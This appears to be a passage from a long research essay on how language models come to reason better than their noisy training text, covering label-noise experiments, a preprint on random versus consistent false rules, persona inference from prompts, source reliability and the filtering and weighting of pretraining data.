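(Each text also takes one bit to record whether its answer is right or wrong, whatever the kind of error.) By this argument, a correct rule should have a large advantage over random errors but almost none over a consistent false rule.

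The table includes the length of the rules, but the training loss does not. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that the compressed file should strictly include the model's weights, because no one could recover the text without them. Developers choose the number of weights in advance, and training minimizes only the compressed length of the text given the model. Any advantage for short rules must therefore come from how training finds the weights. Some evidence for such an advantage appears in *Shape of Thought* (2025), which summarizes earlier studies in which networks learned consistent patterns first and memorized the noise in their data later.

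The shortest code also doesn't require a preference for the right answer, because a model gets the lowest loss by matching how often each answer appears in the data, whether the errors are random or consistent. The claim must then be that real models, which are still imperfect after training, tend to depart from those frequencies in favor of the correct rule.

### Learning from mostly wrong labels

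The best-known early evidence comes from image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with about 10 by pure chance. A small network designed for images still identified 91% of new digits correctly. Less noise was enough to lower accuracy on more complex photographs, but a network trained with ten random labels for every correct one still reached 85% on a set with ten categories.

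During training, each example shifts the network's weights a little. The shifts from random labels go in different directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels for similar images shift the weights the same way. The network needs more correct labels as the proportion of random ones increases. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with 50.

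Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. The network still, in effect, picks the most common label, so a common enough error can mislead it. But it pools labels across many similar images, so it can classify an image that has no labels of its own. If a language model pools examples of the same kind of argument in this way, it matters much less that its training data has no answers to a new LSAT question.

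Written reasoning can contain more kinds of error than a label can. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) fine-tuned a model with 410 million weights on worked solutions to arithmetic problems. They changed digits in some solutions after the working was complete, so the errors didn't carry into later steps. The model learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every solution were altered, and failed only at 90%. When the training text gave final answers without working, accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted examples rose.

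Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model can check a step against several earlier ones, so a single wrong digit has little influence. For their second kind of error, they changed a number while the solution was still being computed, and every later step carried the mistake forward, which undermines this checking. These errors did much more damage, even when there were fewer of them. Bad arguments in ordinary text are probably more like the second kind, because a writer who makes a false assumption usually goes on to reason from it.

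A network can also memorize errors if it sees them often enough. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025) describes an experiment with 800,000 addition examples, of which 1,000 or 2,000 were deliberately wrong. Models trained on every token learned the wrong answers more slowly than models trained only on the critical tokens, and reached higher accuracy on new problems. Their accuracy eventually declined too, but later than that of the other models.

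### Each problem once right and once wrong

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a preprint, compares random errors with a false rule that is as simple as the true one, which none of the experiments above does. It uses transformers trained from scratch on contradictory mathematics. In the main experiment, the training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one.

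Krestnikov created random errors by replacing a step with a plausible mistake, such as writing 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. Consistent errors came from applying the same false rule to every problem of a type, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c. Right and wrong solutions were equally common and looked alike, so neither had an advantage in frequency or style.

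When errors take many forms, comparing the probability of the right solution with that of one wrong solution is a misleading test for a preference. Krestnikov's first version relied on this test. Suppose that a problem has ten possible wrong answers and that a model gives the right one a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The model is as likely to answer wrongly as correctly, but the right answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong one. In a comparison between the two, the right answer therefore accounts for 50/55, or 91%, of their combined probability.

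The latest version therefore lists every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced for a problem and calculates the right answer's share against all of them:

share = P(right) / [P(right) + Σⱼ P(wrongⱼ)]

If the training data contains each problem once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, a model that matches those frequencies will answer correctly 50% of the time, however many forms the errors take. A higher percentage means that the model favors the right answer.

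These are the results for random errors:

| Weights | Pairs in which the right answer was more probable | Right answer's share against all possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

For the largest of these models, the right answer's share was 77.6% when compared only with the one error in the training text, but 59.0% when compared with all possible errors. The share fell because the model had not fully memorized which error went with which problem and had spread some probability over the others. The true preference for the right answer is therefore about 9 points above the neutral 50%, not the roughly 28 points suggested by the comparison with a single error.

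The smaller models' shares below 50% may reflect weak mathematics rather than a preference for errors. A model that is bad at mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong answers, whatever text it was trained on. In a related experiment, Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions only, and the right answer's share was 99.7% for the model with 86 million weights but 64.1% for the one with 3.5 million. Lack of skill could therefore hide a small preference for correct answers in the smaller models.

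When the errors were consistent, models of every size showed no preference for right answers. When Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length, the right answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. In a second set of training texts, each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, but not both. Training on these texts gave nearly the same results at 86 million weights, with 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against consistent ones.

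Giving the correct answer a 59% share on every problem, where 50% would be ideal, adds less than 0.02 to the average loss on an answer, so training does little to remove this preference once it exists. The preference also persists when correct answers are in the minority. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct answer 20%. The model with 86 million weights gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% among solutions of equal length.

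A model will usually prefer a consistent error if even a modest majority of the solutions contain it. Krestnikov tested this on the smallest model, using the pairwise measure, which is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, it favored the false answer in 90% of pairs. These results don't mean that the model exaggerated the majority, because a model that matched the 60% frequency exactly would give the false answer a 60% probability on every problem and so prefer it in every pair.

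Krestnikov tested the same contrast by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the consistent version, "France" became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo" throughout. Models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out the consistent false geography either. With random replacements, they preferred the true paragraph in about 70% of pairs, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from that figure. There are so many possible replacements that even a model with no preference for truth would choose the true paragraph in almost every pair.

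### Errors that a model can predict

A consistent false rule is shorter to write down than random errors, and a model can use it to predict which wrong answer will come next. Krestnikov designed a further experiment to find out which of these two differences matters, using larger models and problems that were not in the training text.

Each wrong answer in this experiment was the correct product plus an offset from a fixed table of ten. A "selector" determined which offset was used. In the easiest version, the selector was the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. For example, if the table's offset for the digit 3 is 20, the false answer to 23 × 14 is 342 instead of 322, and a model that learns the table can predict it. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. In the hardest version, the selector depended on all the numbers in the problem, and there were more possible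 wrong answers. No model learned this version, although its errors also followed a definite rule.

| How the wrong answer is chosen | Right answer's share, 474 million weights | Right answer's share, 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a rule based on all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
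| By one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule for every problem | 49.9% | 49.3% |

The second row is the most informative. Its errors follow a one-line rule, but the models never learned it, so they processed them like random errors. The outcome depends on whether models learn the pattern in the errors during training, which a short description does not guarantee.

The right answer was still more probable than the particular false answer that the selector picked, with a 65.1% share against that answer alone, so the 43.4% does not necessarily show a preference for the false rule. The two figures imply that the model gave roughly a quarter of the probability to the selected answer and a third to other wrong answers. A model that had fully learned the selector would have given the selected answer about half. The right answer's low share may therefore come from a partly learned rule that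 made the model less certain of the right answer. Krestnikov says that the saved results are not enough to distinguish this from a shift toward the false rule. The training texts for the random and one-digit versions also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the mathematics.

### The claims Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the preprint claimed that a model prefers correct answers more strongly when the errors take longer to describe. Its most striking evidence came from adding a second false rule and choosing at random which of the two applied to each problem. The share of pairs in which the model preferred the right answer rose from 47% to 78%, and with ten rules it reached 88%.

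This result disappeared under the corrected measure. The right answer's share was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The extra rules had spread the errors over more forms, so each error became less probable but their total probability did not fall. A second experiment lengthened the false system by making it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the model with 86 million weights, the right answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against a single error, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all possible errors. Krestnikov now says the preference does not depend on the length of the false system.

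The 55.6% in that experiment is the one exception to the finding that models do not filter out a consistent false rule. A single constant allows only one false rule and one possible wrong answer, yet the right answer's share ranged from 55.6% to 63.0% across the four sizes. Krestnikov built this rule differently from the other consistent ones and does not establish which of its properties made the difference.

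Krestnikov also withdrew two smaller claims. The first was that consistent errors do slightly better than correct answers. They had seemed to only because their solutions were shorter, and shorter texts tend to receive higher probabilities. The second was that the preference against random errors appears at every model size, but it is absent at some sizes.

These corrections make the remaining results more credible, but they also show how easily a choice of measure can create an effect. Krestnikov worked alone, and no one appears to have published an independent replication by October 2026. Nearly all the evidence comes from artificial mathematics. On new problems, the preference appeared clearly only in models with 418 million weights or more, which used a newer network design. A model of almost the same size with an older design reached only 51.2%, so the design may matter. The models with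 more than a billion weights had only two training runs for most conditions and processed less than half of their training text. All the models tested are far smaller than those that do well on the LSAT.

The closest independent evidence comes from a paper on a different question. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained small transformers to add long numbers, partly by having them learn from their own answers to longer problems. The models still learned to add when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the answers to 19-digit problems. Errors with a pattern, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more harm than random ones. The models' own errors also did more harm than random errors of about the same frequency. These results fit Krestnikov's contrast, but the models had already learned to add shorter numbers, and the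 training text did not pair each right answer with a wrong one.

### What this suggests about Linda and the LSAT

In the Linda problem, most people choose the option that best fits the description. That rule is short and makes their error easy to predict, and it works just as well for a description of a shy man who might be a librarian. If Krestnikov's results carry over to ordinary text, training will not filter out such an error merely because it is false, and which rule the model learns will depend mostly on how often the training text follows each one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also lists errors in the training text as one reason why base models make false statements, and adds that post-training reduces some common misconceptions.

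This account explains Dorst's altered versions of the problem better than voting on answers does. A model that has learned to choose the best-fitting option can apply that rule to any name and job, even ones for which the training text contains no answers.

Choosing what fits a description is also a useful rule for a model to learn. In most texts, a character who studied philosophy and marched against nuclear power goes on to say and do things that suit such a person, so a model that has learned this rule predicts the text better. The rule leads to an error only when the model applies it to a question about probability, so it would be too simple to call the rule false.

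The mistakes people make on the LSAT are more mixed. Some are unpredictable, such as misreading a date in the library question or losing track of the five choices, and these should largely cancel out in training. But "it happened afterward, so it happened because of it" is as short and predictable a rule as the one people apply to Linda. Models avoid this reasoning on the exam, and the simple contrast between random and consistent errors doesn't explain why any better than voting does.

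One possible reason is that a false rule in ordinary text conflicts with other parts of the text. If the laptops had brought in the extra visitors, the number should stay high after the other library reopens. A model that accepted the librarian's conclusion would predict a story in which the number falls again less well. Krestnikov's consistent false rules mostly created no such conflicts. One experiment introduced them by adding steps that checked results against another area of mathematics. With these checks, models with 3.5 million weights preferred the right answer in 71% of pairs, compared with 47% without them. For models with 86 million weights, the figures were 61% and 51%. Krestnikov measured this only with pairwise comparisons, so the figures may exaggerate the effect.

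Even against random errors, a share of 59% is far below an LSAT score of 98%. Part of the gap could come from how a model picks its answer, since a low temperature turns a small lead into near certainty. In Krestnikov's models, correct answers had no such lead over errors that followed a consistent rule. When writing out its most probable solution, the model with 86 million weights solved 52.8% of the problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. But the 52.8% partly reflects the same vote-splitting as in the chess experiment.

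Ease of learning therefore adds less to the vote than the first version of the preprint suggested. It mainly explains how a model can pool many examples into a rule and apply it to a new question. A large model can learn both the conjunction rule and the habit of choosing what fits, since each is short and helps to predict some texts. Something in the question must determine which one it applies to the Linda problem.

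## Does the model infer what kind of writer would answer?

The author of a statistics textbook would apply the conjunction rule to the Linda problem, while a magazine columnist would probably choose the description that fits. A model that has learned to predict both will answer according to which of them the prompt suggests. On this account, a model predicts the kind of writer who would produce the text in front of it, who may be much better or much worse than average:

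P(answer | prompt) = Σ_w P(w | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, w)

The sum is over kinds of writer, w. In each term, the first factor is how strongly the prompt indicates that kind of writer, and the second is how likely such a writer is to give the answer.

Suppose the training text contains only answer keys, which are right 90% of the time, and casual chat, which is right 30% of the time.

| Prompt | Weight on answer keys | Calculation | Right answers |
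|---|---|---|---|
| No clue to the source | 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 60% |
| Exam layout | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 84% |
| Casual wording | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 | 36% |

The training text is the same in all three rows. If it contains equal amounts of answer keys and chat, and the exam layout is nine times as common in answer keys as in chat, a prompt in that layout raises the weight on answer keys from 50% to 90%.

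Next-token training rewards this kind of inference. A model that cannot tell the two sources apart has an average loss of at least 0.67 on each answer, while one that always recognizes the source can reach 0.47. The second model is still matching frequencies, but in similar contexts instead of the whole training text. Dorst's first premise then fails, because a model could reproduce its training text faithfully and still do much better on exams than the average writer.

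*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to describe base models. It compares seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. A model that has captured the variety of human writing should predict people's replies about as well as its own. The base models came close to this, but the post-trained ones predicted their own replies much better than people's. These were ordinary conversations, so the comparison provides little evidence about right and wrong answers.

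*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these persist, inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. *R²A* (2026) distinguishes selecting a persona from carrying it out, and these two steps correspond to the two factors in the formula. A model can therefore give a wrong answer because it predicts a careless writer's answer accurately or because it predicts a careful writer's answer badly.

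### Average and particular writers

In reply to Dorst's argument, critics said that language models predict what the particular person suggested by the context would write, rather than what the average internet user would. With the right prompt, they said, that person could even be the physicist Richard Feynman.

Dorst agreed that context matters but pointed out that his prompts contained very little of it. Even then, GPT-4 had a default way of answering that was far above average. He said it could write the code for a diagram better than 99% of people, yet it committed the conjunction fallacy as most people do. He asked why this contrast should be affected by the fact that GPT-4 can be prompted to speak differently.

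His reply shows that GPT-4 was not imitating the average person, a point his critics had also made. But even a short prompt is evidence about who would answer it. People who cannot write code for diagrams rarely post any, so the people who answer requests for it usually can. Almost anyone feels able to say whether Linda is a feminist bank teller. A model could therefore be excellent at diagrams and poor at Linda problems by default, because different people answer the two kinds of question. Nobody seems to have measured who answers them online, so this is only a possible explanation.

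Post-training may also explain much of the default that Dorst observed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how post-training gives a model a standard character, the Assistant. Kang and colleagues argue that this makes the persona largely independent of the context.

Another critic noted that GPT-4 often gave a better answer when told that its first one contained an obvious error, and took this as a sign that it can act like several different people. Dorst replied that people also improve when told of an error. Someone who says that the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem will usually find the mistake when told the answer is wrong.

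### Changing only the source

The most direct test is to give one model the same questions and change only the apparent source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on documents that each began with the address of the website they came from. For the last tenth of training they left the addresses out, so that the models would also work without them. They then put different addresses before the questions in four tests of common sense and school science. These are the results for a model with 1.6 billion weights:

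| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 69.6% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 53.6% | 66.7% | 41.1% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 60.9% | 70.7% | 45.7% | 52.4% |

The trivia site scored highest and the message board lowest on every test. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but the 7.3-point gap between the two sites on CommonsenseQA is not. The weights were identical, so the address alone caused that gap, though it is still far smaller than the one between 84% and 36% in the invented example.

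A model trained without web addresses hardly benefited from them. When Gao and colleagues chose a suitable address for each of ten tests, its average score rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%, while the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. Putting Wikipedia's address first made both models' text less toxic, so an ordinary model can pick up a source's manner without becoming more accurate. Ordinary wording may be a better cue for such models, since Gao and colleagues cite a study in which phrases like "according to Wikipedia" improved performance.

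The model trained with addresses also learned more efficiently, matching the average score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, which suggests that the benefit came from learning which documents belonged together. Gao and colleagues propose that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or that it may just organize what it learns better, regardless of source quality.

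Without a label, a model has to infer the source from the text, and it may not learn to do this well. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Some models saw labels during training that partly or fully identified the grammar behind a string. At test time, all the models had to complete strings without labels. The table gives the share of completed strings that were grammatical:

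| Symbols given | No labels in training | Labels for three of the five grammar levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% |

The models trained with these labels did slightly better when the beginning was long enough to reveal the grammar, but they failed almost completely when it was only five symbols long. A separate test confirmed that they had not learned to identify the grammar from so few symbols. If the same holds for writers, a model will be least reliable at inferring the writer from short prompts like Dorst's.

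### Predicting truthfulness from the question

If a model infers a writer from the prompt, there should be traces of that inference before it starts to answer. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, looked for these traces in Alpaca, a post-trained model, using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, using only the network's internal activity from the question.

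The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, peaked at about 65%, better than guessing. The score rose as the network processed more of the question. The probe did no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question.

The probe may have detected difficult questions instead of a type of writer. Joshi and colleagues showed that topic alone did not explain the probe's success, since it beat guessing in five of the six largest categories. But questions within a topic also vary in difficulty, which could produce the same result. The researchers think the probe probably picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it.

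They also trained Alpaca further on either truthful or untruthful answers to some of the questions, and then tested it on others that had no facts in common with them. As a control, they trained it on ordinary trivia. The table shows the share of truthful answers, including those to a second set of questions about misconceptions, from a collection called BIG-bench:

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
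|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Learning that blood type does not determine personality cannot teach a model anything about the weather, so training must have changed something more general. Joshi and colleagues think it changed the model's persona. Training on a fifth of the questions had about the same effect as training on four fifths, as expected if training mainly selected a persona the model already had. However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so Alpaca could have improved partly by learning to say "no" more often. On BIG-bench, truthful training raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error, though untruthful training lowered it by much more.

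Other research suggests that models represent personas from early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the model OLMo-3 already had directions in its internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers could still use these directions to influence the model's behavior after post-training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), training a model on stories about human characters passed some of their traits on to the Assistant, which suggests that the model represents the characters and the Assistant in overlapping ways.

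### Simulated writers who are right or wrong about arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether a persona can guide a model's answer to a new kind of question. They simulated writers who produced equations with invented operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. For example, the true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and the false meaning subtraction, so that they give 1. Truthful writers used an operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful writers used it at most 20% of the time.

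A small transformer learned to predict equations that seven writers wrote using four operators. In training, three of the writers used every operator, but the others never used the last one, so the model had to infer how they would use it.

In one version, two of the three fully observed writers were truthful about every operator and the third about none. The model favored the true meaning of the fourth operator for a writer who had been truthful about the first three, and the false meaning for one who had been untruthful. In the other version, each of the three writers was truthful about only two operators. The model then favored the false meaning of the fourth operator even for the most truthful of the four remaining writers, because the most similar writer in its training data had been wrong about that operator.

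This result helps explain how a model could answer a new LSAT question when nobody has posted the answer. A writer who has been right about many other arguments will probably be right about this one, and a model can use that pattern if writers who are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others. But the model in this experiment had already learned the fourth operator's true meaning from other writers, so the persona only determined which meaning it used.

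Further probes supported this interpretation. Just before the model answered for the most truthful of the four writers, one probe recovered the true answer 100% of the time and another recovered the false answer 79% of the time. For the least truthful writer, the figures were 93% and 96%. Control probes for unrelated answers reached at most 48%. The model apparently computed both answers and then used the one that suited the writer. A large model might do the same with a Linda problem, though nobody has shown that it does.

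The experiment left out much of what makes real text difficult. Each equation was labeled with its writer, and the true and false answers were equally hard to compute. On the LSAT, a model has to infer the writer from the wording, and finding the flaw in an argument usually takes more work than accepting its conclusion.

### Learning more from some sources than others

Source reliability may also affect how much a model learns from a text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with made-up aliases. Separate statements identified the person behind an alias, and each started with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and statements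 with the other never did. For instance, if a statement with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen".

In a second stage, the model saw only statements about new aliases, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them. It then answered questions about these aliases better when the statements had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it became noticeable in models with about a billion weights.

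When the reliable tag was right for 95% of aliases and the unreliable one for only 5%, the model made more use of false statements with the reliable tag than of true statements with the unreliable one. The model also saw some statements with a tag it had never seen before, and it did better after these than after statements with the reliable tag when the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias. The researchers could not explain this result, and they tested only artificial data.

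Style can affect learning in a similar way. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles. They trained Llama 2 on both and checked which version of each fact had the higher probability under the model. The newspaper version was more probable than the novel version in 63.9% of cases and more probable than the social media version in 60.7%. Correctly spelled versions were more probable than poorly spelled ones in 59.5%. Newspaper and scientific report versions were almost evenly split, at 50.3%. In a series of models, the advantage of newspaper style over social media grew with model size.

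Li and colleagues argue that a model learns to favor styles whose content agrees with most of its other training text. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported either the newspapers or the novels. The model's preference for newspapers disappeared when the biographies supported both equally, and reversed when they supported the novels nine to one.

If that explanation is right, models favor sources that agree with other text, and such agreement is a sign of truth only where most text is true. This would favor careful sources on many factual questions, but it would not correct an error that most writers share. It could even make a source that corrects such an error look less reliable.

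### Answers that no writer has

The result that Zhang and colleagues proved for experts applies here too. At a temperature of 1, a mixture of writers cannot be more accurate than the best of them. Clever prompting also cannot easily draw out knowledge that no writer in the training text had, because there is no such writer for the prompt to point to. Suppose a base model had somehow worked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. It would still be unlikely to write that proof after the words "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis", because on the web these words usually introduce a failed attempt. Dating the page to 2050 would not help much, since pages with future dates are mostly fiction.

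Sutskever suggests that a model could work out what a more capable person would do, which might be a way around this. The training text may also contain pieces of knowledge that nobody has combined. But a model that could combine them would still need a context that made the new answer a likely continuation.

The limit hardly matters for the LSAT, because the people who write the test know the answers. A model that always predicted their answer key correctly would score 180. But it would still have to work out the answers to a new test, so inferring the right kind of writer cannot replace the ability to reason through the questions.

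Models may also misjudge writers. According to *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), models' predictions of people's choices match a classic theory of rational choice more closely than the choices themselves do. GPT-5's election forecasts are consistent with this, since they contained far fewer conjunction fallacies than the forecasts of the people whose roles it took on.

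### How to test the account on the Linda problem

The original Linda problem appears mainly in textbooks and articles about the conjunction fallacy, which also explain the right answer. With a different name, job and political cause, the problem looks more like a character sketch or a personality quiz, where the intended description is usually the one that fits the character. This would explain why GPT-4 passed the original and failed Dorst's altered versions.

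In Tversky and Kahneman's rating-scale results, 64% of the statistically trained graduate students and 18% of the other students avoided the fallacy, which gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If a prompt leads the model to put 90% of the weight on writers like the graduate students, the formula gives 59% right answers. With only 10%, it gives 23%. At a temperature near zero, the model would be right every time in the first case and wrong every time in the second. Jev showed this pattern, since it was always right on the original problem and always wrong on an edited one.

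Memorization explains the same results, since a model may have memorized the answer to the original problem. The persona account is also flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. If GPT-4 had answered an altered Linda problem correctly, a defender of the account could have said that it was predicting an answer key, because the problem still ends with a question and a choice of answers, as an exam question does.

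A better test would keep the wording of an altered problem the same and change only the text before it. Researchers could begin with a few geography or chemistry questions, answered correctly in one version and with common mistakes in the other. If the model infers a careful or careless writer from these answers, the right answer to the Linda problem should be more probable in the first version. If the model is relying on memory of the original problem, there should be no difference. A heading from a probability textbook would be less informative, because it also implies that "probable" is meant in its mathematical sense.

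The test should use a base model and record the probability of each answer, so that neither the Assistant's character nor a low temperature affects the result. Repeating the comparison with new LSAT questions would show whether the apparent writer matters there too. Researchers could first have the model predict what kind of publication each altered problem comes from, then check whether those predictions match the problems it gets right. This order would keep anyone from choosing the writer after seeing the answers.

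## How do developers give reliable text more weight?

Developers throw away most of the web pages they collect and repeat some of the rest, so one page may count seven times and another not at all. The resulting training text isn't a fair sample of what people post online, though Dorst treats it as one by comparing GPT-4 with the average internet user. If the pages developers favor also contain better reasoning, a model could match the frequencies in its training text exactly and still reason better than the average person online.

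### From web pages to training text

The Allen Institute for AI has published the full method for building its Olmo 3 models, including the training text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules to filter out spam, very short pages and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original number.

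Removing duplicates makes widely copied answers less common in the training data. If a thousand websites copy an article that repeats a popular misconception, deduplication leaves one copy. It doesn't remove versions written in different words, so it reduces copied errors more than errors that many people express in their own words. It also removes copies of good explanations, and Ettinger and colleagues note that often-copied pages tend to be somewhat better than others. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a large public collection of web text, reports an extreme case in which deduplication kept 10% of the text in one older crawl. That 10% contained more ads and lists of keywords than the 90% it removed.

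The next step is a quality classifier, a small program that scores every page. OpenAI already used one for GPT-3. According to *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI kept a small portion of Common Crawl that resembled high-quality reference texts. Ettinger and colleagues trained their classifier to distinguish random web pages from chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and explanations from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". They sorted the pages into 24 topics, and each topic into 20 tiers by score. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times.

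They also decided how much to take from each source. Dividing the tokens used in training by the tokens available gives the average number of times the model read each one:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of training text | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
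| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers from arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Training used the mathematics pages about eight times as often as the average Common Crawl page. It included less than one full pass through Wikipedia, so a reputation for reliability clearly did not determine these weights.

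Ettinger and colleagues chose them by experiment. They trained many tiny models, each with 30 million weights and a different mix of sources, and measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on a set of benchmarks. They used these results to fit formulas that predict the score of any mix, then picked the mix with the best predicted score among those that repeated no source more than about four to seven times. The chosen mix contained far more science, mathematics and software pages than the web does. In a test on larger models, this mix made predictions worse on only 13 of 54 tasks.

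This procedure indirectly favors correctness in pretraining, because the developers chose the text by how well small models trained on it predict right answers. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, code, science, reading and general knowledge, but none tests for the conjunction fallacy. A mix chosen this way could improve exam scores without reducing errors on the Linda problem, which is the kind of difference Dorst asks his opponents to explain. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it chose GPT-4's training text this way.

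### What repetition does to the loss

Suppose that source s contains nₛ answers to some kind of question, that a share fₛ of them is right, and that the model reads the source rₛ times. If the model cannot tell the sources apart and gives the right answer a probability of q, its total loss on these answers is

L = − Σₛ rₛ nₛ [fₛ log q + (1 − fₛ) log(1 − q)]

The number of passes multiplies a source's part of the loss, just as extra copies of the text would. A model that matches frequencies therefore gives the right answer its share after this weighting:

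q = Σₛ rₛ nₛ fₛ / Σₛ rₛ nₛ

Suppose again that answer keys are right 90% of the time and casual chat 30%, and that 300 of 1,000 answers come from keys and 700 from chat.

| Treatment | Answers from keys | Answers from chat | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything once | 300 | 700 | 48.0% |
| Drop half of the chat | 300 | 350 | 57.7% |
| Also read the keys four times | 1,200 | 350 | 76.5% |

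Most of the answers people write here are wrong, yet a model that matches the frequencies in the last row is right three times out of four. At a low temperature, it would be right every time.

Favoring a source helps only if that source is better at the question. Suppose that on altered Linda problems the careful source is right 40% of the time and the chat is right 30% of the time. The same treatment then raises the share of right answers only from 33.0% to 37.7%, and at a low temperature the model is wrong every time, both before and after the treatment.

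The benefit of repeating a text also fades. Once a model predicts the text well, its loss on that text is low, so another pass changes the weights less. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefit fell rapidly after a handful of passes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection trained its model Beam on the best English web text only about twice and dropped the bottom 55%. Training on all the retained text equally often would have taken about 10% more computing to reach the same loss.

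### Changing only the filter

Finished models differ in so many ways that comparing their scores tells us little about their training text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) changes only the text and keeps the model, the training settings and the number of tokens the same. One set of runs used models with 7 billion weights to compare classifiers that had learned from different examples of good text. Each classifier kept the top 10% of pages.

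| Examples of good text | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and popular Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| A mix like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3's filter | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages | 34.7 | 25.0 |

(The average is on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. On MMLU, guessing gets 25%.)

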